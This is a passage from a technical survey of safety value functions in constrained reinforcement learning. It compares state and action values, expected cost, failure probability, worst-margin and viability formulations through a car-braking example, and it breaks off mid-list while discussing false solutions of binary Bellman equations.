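# Safety value functions in constrained reinforcement learning: values of states and values of actions

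## Constrained decision problems and the two kinds of value function

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits. For example, a car should arrive quickly without hitting anything, and a treatment policy should improve a patient's condition without exceeding a safe dose. To respect such limits, an agent needs to predict violations, and it usually learns a safety value function to do so, alongside its usual prediction of reward. This function can assign a number to a situation alone, or to a situation together with the action the agent is about to take.

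### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probabilities of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

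The agent cares about the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its value, and at 0, only the current step matters. Any value below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the process never stops. With $\gamma=1$, the sum is still well defined if episodes end or the rewards eventually become zero.

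Returns vary from run to run, so one works with expectations. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

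Going from $Q$ to $V$ takes only the policy. Going from $V$ to $Q$ takes the transition probabilities, that is, a model of the environment. Substituting either equation into the other gives the Bellman equations for the policy, in which each function appears on both sides:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')$$

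For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions. The optimal values satisfy $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$ and

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

An agent that has $Q^*$ can act well by picking the action with the largest value in the current state, but with only $V^*$ it must first work out where each action leads.

### Adding a limit on cost

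An MDP has a single reward, and a requirement such as "crash in at most one trip in a thousand" does not fit naturally inside it. The usual remedy comes from operations research. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, that minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. In safe reinforcement learning the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) normally has a reward to maximise and a separate cost $c(s,a)$ to hold down. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular of seven ways to state a safety constraint:

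$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(\rho)\le b.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, $b$ is the limit, and the subscripts mark whether the value adds up rewards or costs. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Cost values obey the same Bellman equations as reward values, with $c$ in place of $r$. Smaller cost values are safer, so a minimum replaces the maximum when the question is how safe an agent could be. Costs need not be discounted. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) treats expected total cost as the general case and discounted cost as a special case of it. To see the connection, $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the process survives to the next step.

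Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward gives an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of this mixed reward is exactly $V_r^\pi-\lambda V_c^\pi$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight $\lambda$ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Knowing the cost limit is not enough to set $\lambda$, because the right weight also depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the starting states. An algorithm therefore has to search for $\lambda$, and it needs the cost value by itself to check whether the current policy is over the limit.

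Even a correctly weighted penalty may not be enough to replace a constraint. Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state counterexample to the idea that a single reward suffices for any goal. The agent can stay or move right from the left state, but can only stay in the right state. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. Moving right earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second, constraining reward. Staying in the right state earns +1 on both, and staying in the left state earns nothing. The expected second reward must not fall below zero.

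Suppose the agent starts on the left three times out of four. Always moving right gives a second reward of −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Always staying satisfies the constraint but earns only 0.25 on the main reward. The best policy stays on the left with probability 2/3, which makes the second reward exactly zero and the main reward 0.5. If the two rewards are combined with weight $\lambda$ on the second, moving right is worth $1-\lambda$ and staying is worth 0, so the agent always moves when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stays when it is above 1. At exactly 1 every policy ties, including the one that breaks the constraint, so no weight singles out the best policy. A weight above 1 does satisfy the constraint here, but the agent then earns only half the main reward of the best policy.

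A second difference from ordinary MDPs is that the best policy in this example randomises and depends on the starting distribution, whereas without constraints some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. If the agent begins on the left only 60% of the time, the best probability of staying drops to 1/3. Allowing only deterministic policies also makes the problem computationally hard. Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

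Keeping the cost value separate also has practical advantages. A mixed value of −0.5 might describe a slow, harmless policy or a fast, dangerous one, while separate values distinguish the two. When the weight on cost changes, the two estimates for a given policy remain correct and only their weighted sum needs recomputing.

### A car braking before a wall

A car approaches a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the driver brakes, coasts or accelerates, changing the speed by −1, 0 or +1; a change that would take the speed outside its range has no effect. The car then moves forward by its *new* speed. It crashes only if $d$ falls below 0, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. There are no other costs and no discounting. Since an episode contains at most one crash, the expected total cost is the probability of crashing.

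Suppose a driver always brakes except at (d=1, v=1), where the driver picks one of the three actions uniformly at random. Braking there brings the speed to 0, and the car stays at distance 1 forever. Coasting takes the car to distance 0 at speed 1, and the driver then brakes in time. Accelerating raises the speed to 2 and puts the car at distance −1. The cost values of brake, coast and accelerate at (1, 1) are therefore 0, 0 and 1, and the state value is their average, 1/3.

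The table gives the same quantities for a few other states. Its last column is the lowest cost that any driver could achieve.

| State (d, v) | Q, brake | Q, coast | Q, accelerate | V, this driver | V, safest driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The state value of 1/3 at (1, 1) is the correct probability of a crash, but it is little help in choosing an action. An icy patch where every action, including braking, leads to a crash one time in three would also have a state value of 1/3. At (1, 1) the driver can remove all the danger by not accelerating, while on the ice no choice made at that point helps. Only $Q$ distinguishes the two cases, because it gives each action its own value and $V$ averages over them.

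At (2, 1) the state value errs in the other direction if a learning agent treats it as permission to accelerate. It is 0 because *this* driver brakes there. Accelerating instead leads to distance 0 at speed 2, from which no action avoids the wall, so the cost value of accelerating is 1 even though the first step incurs no cost. (With a discount factor of 0.9 it would be 0.9, because the crash comes one step later.)

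The action value $Q^\pi$ separates the first action from the policy, but it still depends on everything the policy does afterward. Coasting at (2, 1) has a value of 1/3 only because it leads to (1, 1), where the driver is careless. If the safest driver took over after the first action, the value of coasting would be 0. Anyone defining a safety estimate therefore has to choose whether to include the policy's later behavior.

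The difference between the two values is called the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. At (1, 1) it is −1/3 for braking, −1/3 for coasting and +2/3 for accelerating, and it averages to zero under the driver's policy. When the values measure cost, a negative advantage means the action is safer than the policy's average. The advantage ranks the actions in a state but doesn't show how dangerous the state is. All the advantages are zero both at (1, 0), where no action can go wrong on the next move, and at (0, 2), where every action does.

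The CMDP limit is coarser still, because it also averages over starting states. Suppose nine trips in ten start from a standstill at distance 5, where the driver keeps the brake on, and one in ten starts from (1, 1). The expected cost is 1/30, or about 0.033, which satisfies a limit of 0.05 even though a third of the trips that start at (1, 1) hit the wall.

### Learning the values from experience

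Nobody needs the transition probabilities to estimate these numbers. Model-free methods work from observed transitions: a state, the action taken, the cost and the next state. The basic technique is temporal-difference learning, which nudges each estimate towards the observed cost plus the current estimate for what comes next. With a step size $\alpha$, the update for state values is

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[c+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big],$$

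and for action values

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[c+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $a'$ is an action that the policy would choose in $s'$. After a crash there is no next state, and the next value counts as 0.

Suppose the estimate of $V$ at (1, 1) has reached its correct value, 1/3, and the step size is 0.1. The estimate then rises to 0.4 if the driver accelerates and falls to 0.3 if the driver brakes or coasts. It keeps fluctuating around 1/3 and settles only if the step size shrinks over time. The three action values don't change once learned, because in this car each action from (1, 1) always has the same consequence. However, there are three numbers to learn instead of one, each from its own share of the data.

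The choice of update also depends on which policy produced the data. Data are on-policy when they come from the policy under evaluation and off-policy when they come from another one, such as an older version of the agent or a human. Suppose the logged driver, at (1, 1), brakes half the time, coasts a quarter of the time and accelerates a quarter of the time. The plain update for $V$ then settles around 1/4, which is that driver's crash rate. To recover 1/3, the update must weight each transition by the action's probability under the policy being evaluated divided by its probability under the driver's policy. Accelerations get a weight of 4/3, and 1/4 times 4/3 is 1/3. The $Q$ update needs no such weight on the first action, because the action is part of the input; only the next action $a'$ has to come from the policy being evaluated. Replacing $Q(s',a')$ with the minimum over all next actions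 gives Q-learning for costs, which estimates the values of the safest policy from off-policy data.

None of this makes up for missing experience. If the logs contain no examples of accelerating at (1, 1), reweighting cannot correct $V$, because there are no samples of that action to reweight. A neural network trained to represent $Q$ will still output a number for accelerating there, which is the fatal action, but that number is an extrapolation.

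Anyone building an agent that must stay within a limit therefore has to choose what the learned safety function takes as input. A function of the state is smaller, and it describes how dangerous a situation is under a particular policy. A function of the state and the action can compare the available actions directly, provided the data cover them. Which of the two should represent safety, what models and data does that choice require, and what guarantees does it allow?

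## What a safety value can measure

A safety value can measure the expected total cost, the probability of ever crashing, the closest approach to the wall, or whether a crash is still avoidable. Each of these four quantities can be defined for states ($V$) or for actions ($Q$), and each satisfies its own recursion, an equation that gives the value now in terms of the value one step later.

### Expected cost and the chance of failure

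A CMDP limits the expected discounted cost. The state and action forms of this cost, $V_c^\pi$ and $Q_c^\pi$, obey the Bellman equations given earlier, with the cost in place of the reward. Each value combines the likelihood, size and timing of costs in a single number. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.35 could mean a certain crash ten steps away, a 35% chance of crashing right now, or a string of minor costs. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to this measure because a collision can happen in a single time step. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, not just on average over the trip.

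The probability of ever failing is easier to interpret. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that explodes if the pressure gets too high. The plant's yield is a natural reward, but it seems wrong to subtract the cost of an explosion from it when people could die. They therefore keep a second value function, the probability that the policy ever enters an error state. If $F$ is the set of failure states, then

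$$V_f^\pi(s)=\begin{cases}1 & s\in F\\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q_f^\pi(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad Q_f^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_f^\pi(s'),$$

where the action form applies to states that have not failed. Replacing the average over actions with a minimum gives the best achievable value.

As with the car, this probability equals the expected total cost when failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this identity for states, and *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) derives it for state-action pairs. The identity requires that failure end the episode, since otherwise the total counts repeated failures. It also requires that there be no discounting, because a discounted risk can be lower than the true risk but never higher. Without discounting, however, the recursion can have false solutions besides the true one.

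### The worst margin

A probability of zero doesn't show how narrowly the car avoided the wall. For that one needs a safety margin $g(s)$, a number that is negative exactly when $s$ is a failure. In the car's case it is the distance $d$. The worst-margin value is the smallest margin from now on. When each action has one definite outcome $s'=f(s,a)$ and the policy is deterministic,

$$V_g^\pi(s)=\min_{t\ge 0} g(s_t)=\min\{g(s),\,V_g^\pi(s')\}.$$

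The best achievable version assumes the safest possible actions. *CrossSafe* (2026) states its recursion in the standard form, and the action form follows from it:

$$V_g^*(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\,\max_a V_g^*(f(s,a))\Big\},\qquad Q_g^*(s,a)=\min\{g(s),\,V_g^*(f(s,a))\}.$$

Taking the maximum of $Q_g^*$ over actions gives $V_g^*$. These equations come from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to work out which states a system can be kept in or forced into. When there are disturbances such as wind, the theory also takes the worst case over them. Random outcomes need more care, because the average margin can look safe even when some outcomes are crashes.

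At (1, 1) the car's present margin is 1. Braking stops it there, so the worst margin stays at 1. Coasting takes it to distance 0, where it can still stop, so the worst margin is 0. Accelerating puts it at −1. The state value is the highest of these worst margins, 1. At (0, 2) the present margin is 0, but even braking only reduces the speed to 1, so the car ends up at −1 and the state value is −1.

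| State (d, v) | Margin now | Q, brake | Q, coast | Q, accelerate | V, safest driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

A car at distance $d$ from the wall and speed 0 or 1 can stop without getting any closer, so its value is $d$. At speed 2 it moves one unit closer before it stops, so its value is $d-1$.

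The worst margin can distinguish actions that have the same failure probability. With the safest driver in control afterward, braking and coasting at (1, 1) both have a failure probability of 0, but braking has a worst margin of 1 and coasting has a worst margin of 0. However, the worst margin does not measure how often or how long the margin is low, because it depends only on the worst moment.

Many papers reverse the sign and track the worst violation, so that smaller values are safer. Some also cut the scale off at zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), defines the violation as zero in every acceptable state, so the value is zero whenever the system can remain in acceptable states. Such a value still separates safe states from unsafe ones, but it is the same for all safe actions.

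### States that are already doomed

The state (0, 2) has not failed, but no action can save it. This is why a rule such as "never enter a failure state" is not enough to guide an agent step by step. At some point the agent may have no way left to obey it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) handles this with viability theory, which studies the states from which a system can respect its limits forever. These states form the maximal safe set, or viability kernel. In terms of the worst margin, it is

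$$S_{\text{safe}}=\{s: V_g^*(s)\ge 0\}.$$

For the car it contains every state with $d\ge 0$ except (0, 2).

An action is safe in a state if it leads back into this set. With random outcomes, it must do so with probability 1:

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a: P(S_{\text{safe}}\mid s,a)=1\}.$$

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call unsafe actions "critical" when they are taken from states that are still safe. The car has nine such state-action pairs. Six of them crash immediately. The other three (accelerating at (2, 1), and coasting or accelerating at (2, 2)) lead to (0, 2), where the distance is still acceptable, so checking only the next position would miss them.

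The set can also be computed one step at a time. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) starts with all states that have not failed and repeatedly removes those with no action that is sure to keep the agent inside the remaining set. After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Under suitable continuity conditions, these sets shrink to the maximal safe set. For the car, the first round removes (0, 2), and the second removes nothing because every remaining state has an action that keeps the car inside the set.

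How far ahead a controller looks therefore matters. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes states that are "initially feasible", where some policy meets the constraints the controller currently imposes, from states that are "endlessly feasible", where every policy that meets them leads only to initially feasible states. Suppose the controller only requires that the next position not be past the wall. Then (2, 1) is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible, because accelerating meets the requirement but leads to (0, 2), which is not initially feasible. If the controller instead requires the next state to be in the maximal safe set, every initially feasible state is also endlessly feasible.

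In a noisy world the maximal safe set may be empty, because some small chance of failure may always remain. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the weaker requirement that a policy stay viable over a finite horizon with high probability.

Membership in the safe set is itself a safety value, with only two levels. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, write it as an action value that is 0 for safe pairs and $-\infty$ for doomed ones. If $D$ is 1 when a step causes damage and 0 otherwise, then

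$$B^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D)+\max_{a'}B^*(s',a')\Big].$$

A harmless step adds $\log 1=0$ and a damaging one adds $\log 0=-\infty$. The value of a state is $\max_a B^*(s,a)$, which is 0 whenever at least one action is safe. Any positive probability times $-\infty$ is still $-\infty$, so a state-action pair has the value $-\infty$ if even the best policy would leave some chance of damage. An action with a one-in-a-million risk of damage therefore has the same value as one that always causes damage.

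What the label loses in detail it gains in ease of learning. The learner only has to find out which bad outcomes are possible, not how often they happen. For a finite problem where the learner can sample any state-action pair at will, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair by

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $L$ is the longest delay before an unsafe action can cause damage, and $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. Rare outcomes and long delays slow the search. The method also has to cause some damage to learn, since an action looks safe until it leads to damage.

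One can also grade a state by how many safe actions it has. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) argued for replacing the yes-or-no label on state-action pairs with a graded measure. Massiani and colleagues use the number of viable actions as a sign of how robust a state is. By this count, (1, 1), which has two safe actions, ranks above (1, 2), where only braking is safe, although both states are in the maximal safe set.

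The choice among the four quantities matters less if the only aim is to find the maximal safe set. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that different safety functions can mark the same region as safe, because only the boundary matters. This holds for exact values, but a network that learns one of these functions will make errors, and the size of the function's values near the boundary affects how many states the network misclassifies.

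### A policy's own value and the best achievable value

Both $V$ and $Q$ can measure either what a given policy will do or what the best policy could do. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between $V$ and $Q$. The table illustrates it with a driver who always coasts, giving the worst-margin values at (2, 1).

| Behavior after the first step | V | Q, brake | Q, coast | Q, accelerate |
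|---|---|---|---|---|
| This driver: always coasts | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Safest driver | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Coasting scores −1 with the first driver, who keeps coasting until the car hits the wall, and 1 with the safest driver, who brakes in time. The gap between the first driver's $V$ of −1 and the safest driver's $Q$ of 1 for coasting comes entirely from the change of driver, so it doesn't show that state values are more pessimistic than action values.

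The safe sets differ in the same way. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that the safe set of any one policy lies inside the maximal one. The driver who always coasts is safe only when standing still, but the maximal safe set also includes almost every moving state. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues similarly note that a poor policy's values can mark many state-action pairs as unsafe even though the best policy's values mark them as safe.

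One can use the value of an agent's own policy to determine whether it will crash if it carries on as it is, and the best achievable value to determine whether a crash is still avoidable. Yu and colleagues extend the worst-margin recursion to arbitrary policies because acting on the optimal version alone gives a policy that always seeks the largest margin and neglects the task, for example by keeping a car parked when it should be driving.

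A favorable optimal value also depends on later actions. $Q_g^*$ classifies coasting at (2, 1) as safe assuming later braking. An agent can rely on this value if it also checks every later action. If the values are exact, each safe action leads to a state with at least one safe action, so the agent always has a safe action available.

### Costs on states, actions and transitions

A cost can depend on the present state, on the action, or on the whole transition $(s,a,s')$. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the most general form, $c(s,a,s')$. A cost on states is easy to turn into a cost on state-action pairs. Wachi and colleagues set $c(s,a)$ to 1 when $s$ is unsafe and to 0 otherwise. Every action in a given state then has the same immediate cost, and the actions differ only in the costs that follow.

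A cost on transitions becomes a cost on actions by averaging over next states:

$$c(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s,a,s').$$

Replacing a random cost with its average leaves expected totals unchanged, but it can hide violations of a hard limit, which must hold every time. Suppose an action has a cost of 10 one time in ten and no cost otherwise. Its average cost of 1 satisfies a limit of 2, but the cost of 10 breaks it. For a hard limit, one has to use the largest possible cost.

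Conversely, a limit on actions can be rewritten as a limit on next states when the cost depends only on where the action leads, meaning $c(s,a,s')=\bar c(s')$ for some function $\bar c$. Wang and Zhang assume the cost has this form. A cost for crashing does, because the position after the move determines whether there was a crash. An example from Zhao and colleagues also fits, in which a robot may let go of a glass only on a stable surface. This rule limits an action, but if the state records where the glass is and what supports it, forbidding the states in which the glass is falling has the same effect.

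A limit on braking, perhaps to protect the passengers, does not meet the condition. The car can reach (1, 1) by braking from (2, 2), by coasting from (2, 1) or by accelerating from (2, 0), and no function of the next state alone can penalize braking without also penalizing the other two. Adding the last action to the state solves this, because "at (1, 1) after braking" and "at (1, 1) after coasting" become different states. It also makes the state space larger, so there are more values to learn.

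### Kinds of constraint

After defining a cost or a set of unsafe states, one has to decide what the limit applies to. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations for episodes of fixed length. In the table, $h$ is the step number, $U$ is the set of unsafe states, and $b$ or $b_h$ is the limit.

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h,a_h)\big]\le b$ |
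| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_h \gamma^h \mathbf{1}(s_h\in U)\big]\le b$ |
| Joint chance constraint | $P(s_h\in U\text{ for some }h)\le b$ |
| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c(s_h,a_h)]\le b_h$ for all $h$ |
| Total cost, almost surely | $P\big(\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h,a_h)\le b\big)=1$ |
| Cost at each step, almost surely, fixed limit | $P(c(s_h,a_h)\le b)=1$ for all $h$ |
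| Cost at each step, almost surely, varying limit | $P(c(s_h,a_h)\le b_h)=1$ for all $h$ |

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The expected-cost value fits the first two conditions directly, and the probability of failure fits the third. Worst-margin and binary values suit limits that must hold at every step.

By the union bound, the probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of visits. Limiting the expected undiscounted number of visits can therefore replace a chance constraint, but it is sometimes much too cautious. Suppose a car spends five steps on the wrong side of the road in one trip out of ten, and none in the others. The probability of a violation is 0.1 and the expected number of visits is 0.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0.2 on the probability but not on the expected number of visits. The two numbers are equal when the first violation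 ends the episode.

A limit on a total can become a limit on each step if one keeps track of the remaining budget. The budget starts at $b_0=b$ and changes by

$$b_{h+1}=\frac{b_h-c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma}.$$

Since costs are never negative, the total stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. A driver allowed two hard stops per trip starts with a budget of 2, which falls by 1 with each hard stop, and at 0 another hard stop is forbidden. Wachi and colleagues use this equivalence to show that the two formulations with varying limits at each step are the most general of their kinds, one for limits that hold in expectation and one for limits that hold almost surely. However, the remaining budget depends on earlier costs, so the agent has to include it in its state when the limit must hold almost surely. Yu and colleagues point out that the budget can then serve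 as a safety margin, which lets a worst-margin value handle a cumulative limit.

Wachi and colleagues note that formulations whose constraints must hold almost surely usually give more safety and less reward than those with constraints on expectations.

### The same threshold on V and on Q

Geibel and Wysotzki impose the limit separately on every state of interest, whereas a CMDP averages over starting states. They tested this on a six-by-six grid with 11 error states along two edges, where a move went in the wrong direction 21% of the time. The risk limit was 0.13. The policy with the highest reward exceeded it in two of the 25 non-error states. Their algorithm, which gradually raises the weight on reward, found a policy that kept to the limit in all 25.

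Even a limit on the value of every state can allow actions whose own values exceed it. If the failure probability may be at most 1/3, a limit on $V$ allows the earlier driver who acts at random at (1, 1), where the state value is exactly 1/3. Applying the same limit to the $Q$ of each action the driver might take rules out accelerating, which has a value of 1, but allows braking and coasting, which both have a value of 0.

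$V$ is the average of $Q$ under the policy, so if every action the policy uses has a value of at most $b$, the state does too. The reverse is not true, because when $V$ is at most 1/3, the policy can still give a probability of up to 1/3 to an action that is certain to crash.

Removing an action also changes the values of earlier actions. If the driver stops accelerating at (1, 1), the state value there falls to 0, and the value of coasting at (2, 1) falls from 1/3 to 0. With a limit of 0.3, coasting at (2, 1) fails the test before the change and passes it afterward. An algorithm that screens actions with the values of an old policy may therefore forbid actions that have become harmless.

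The difference matters most in CMDPs whose best policy must randomize. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the best policy moves right from the left state with probability 1/3. If the cost is the negative of the constraining reward, moving costs 1, staying costs 0, and the left state's value is 1/3. A limit on $Q$ below 1 forbids moving and cuts the main reward from 0.5 to 0.25. A limit of 1 or more lets the agent move every time, which breaks the original constraint. A limit on individual actions cannot select the best policy, because that policy depends on how often the agent takes a costly action.

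This problem can be confined to a small part of the policy. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz that, with one constraint, equal discount factors and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. The example shows that one such state can be worth half the reward.

One can instead limit how often the agent takes unsafe actions. Massiani and colleagues cap the probability of each unsafe action at $\delta$, and note that one could also cap their total probability. At (1, 2), where both coasting and accelerating are unsafe, a cap of 0.1 on each allows a total of 0.2. With many unsafe actions, the total can be much larger.

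A positive limit on $Q$ also means something different when $Q$ is calculated for the safest possible behavior after the action. Suppose each step offers an action with a 1% chance of failure, after which the agent could drive with no further risk. The action meets a 1% limit every time, because this $Q$ excludes any risks the agent takes later. But an agent that takes the action a hundred times has a 63% chance of failing. The agent's own $Q^\pi$ would include those later risks.

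State scores learned from data raise a similar difficulty. Wang and Zhang train both a state score and an action score to predict whether the next state will stay in the safe set. Their state score is the average of the action scores under the policy that produced the data. If that policy chose actions uniformly at random, the score of (1, 2) would be 1/3, because braking is the only safe action of the three. A threshold of 1/2 on state scores would wrongly exclude this state, although the same threshold on action scores would correctly allow braking and reject the other two actions. A state threshold therefore has to be low enough to accept states where safe actions are rare in the data.

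Much of this disagreement disappears when the limit is zero. If costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that every action the policy uses has a value of zero, so limits on $V^\pi$ and on $Q^\pi$ are equivalent. Castellano and colleagues show that, when the limit on damage is zero, the constraint types are also equivalent, whether they require an expected total of zero, a total of zero almost surely, or no damage at any step. The best achievable values are an exception, because a failure probability of $V_f^*(s)=0$ means only that some action is safe. For example, the failure probability is 0 at (1, 1), but accelerating there still crashes the car.

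## Why safety equations can have several solutions, and what discounting changes

A learning algorithm adjusts its estimates of a safety value until the two sides of the recursive equation agree, without access to the true values. If other values also satisfy the equation, the algorithm can settle on those instead. This can happen with worst margins and with binary labels of safe and unsafe, for both states and actions, but not with discounted costs.

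### Why a discounted cost has only one solution

Take the equation for the lowest achievable cost and treat its right-hand side as an update rule:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Suppose two guesses, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, differ by at most $D$ anywhere. When both are updated, the immediate costs cancel in their difference. Taking a minimum over actions or an average over next states cannot increase the difference, and the discount multiplies it by $\gamma$, so the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma D$. An update with this property is called a contraction. It cannot have two different solutions, because it would have to leave both unchanged while bringing them closer together. Repeated updates converge to the single solution from any starting guess. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 updates reduce the largest error to below 1% of its original size. The same argument works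 for $V$, with the minimum over actions moved to the front of the update.

If a car is parked at (1, 0) and the driver keeps the brake on, it stays at (1, 0) and incurs zero cost, so the equation is $V=\gamma V$. With discounting ($\gamma<1$), the only solution is 0, but without it ($\gamma=1$), every number is a solution.

The worst-margin equation has no discount. For the same parked car it becomes $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which any number up to 1 satisfies. Taking a minimum with the present margin, or a maximum over actions, never moves two guesses for $V$ further apart, but it may not bring them closer.

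### A false solution for the whole car

The lowest position the car can reach is −2, for instance by accelerating at (0, 1). Suppose that a crashed car stays where it stopped, and set $V=-2$ in every state. Since no margin is lower than −2, the right-hand side of the worst-margin equation is

$$\min\{g(s),-2\}=-2,$$

and the equation holds everywhere. According to this solution every state is unsafe, including a car parked five units from the wall. Setting $Q=-2$ for every state and action satisfies the action form in the same way. So does −3, and two learners that start from −2 and −3 stay exactly 1 apart however many updates they make.

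These are extreme cases of capping the true values at a constant $c$. Any such cap gives another solution, $\min\{V_g^*,c\}$, and the same holds for $Q$. A cap at 0 gives the cut-off scale that some papers use deliberately, while any cap below 0 makes every state and action look unsafe. Fixing the values of crashed cars at their actual margins would rule out −2 here, but a value of −1 in every other state would still satisfy the equation.

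The solution a learner finds depends on its initial estimates. If it starts from the present margins, $V=g$, exact updates can only lower the estimates, which converge to the true values. For the car, one update is enough. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, give the corresponding starting point for action values, which is the smaller of the present margin and the margin after the action. They add that convergence is not guaranteed in general when a neural network approximates the values.

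### What every solution gets right

The false solutions so far were all too cautious, and He and colleagues prove that false solutions never overestimate safety. They study the state-action barrier function, which takes a state and an action and certifies the action without predicting the next state. Larger values mean greater safety. They show that any solution of the action-valued worst-margin equation certifies a safe set, provided it is zero or more for at least one state-action pair. The true value $Q_g^*$ is the largest solution everywhere, so it certifies the largest set.

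If $Q(s,a)=\min\{g(s),\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\}$ is at least zero, then both terms in the minimum are too. So the present state has not failed, and the next state has some action whose value is also at least zero. The same argument applies after the agent takes that action, so the agent can keep choosing such actions and avoid failure forever. An exact solution therefore gives a negative value to every action that makes failure unavoidable, though it may also give negative values to some safe actions.

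Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, describe the solutions more precisely for binary labels. They assume deterministic dynamics and a finite number of actions. Their action value $b(s,a)$ is 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, and it satisfies

$$b(s,a)=i(s)+(1-i(s))\min_{a'}b(s',a'),$$

where $i(s)$ is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. In words, a pair is unsafe if the state has already failed or if every action at the next state is unsafe. Labeling everything unsafe satisfies the equation, since both sides are then 1. For any other solution, let $C$ be the set of states with at least one action labeled 0. Their theorem establishes three facts:

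- Some policy keeps the system inside $C$ forever without failure.
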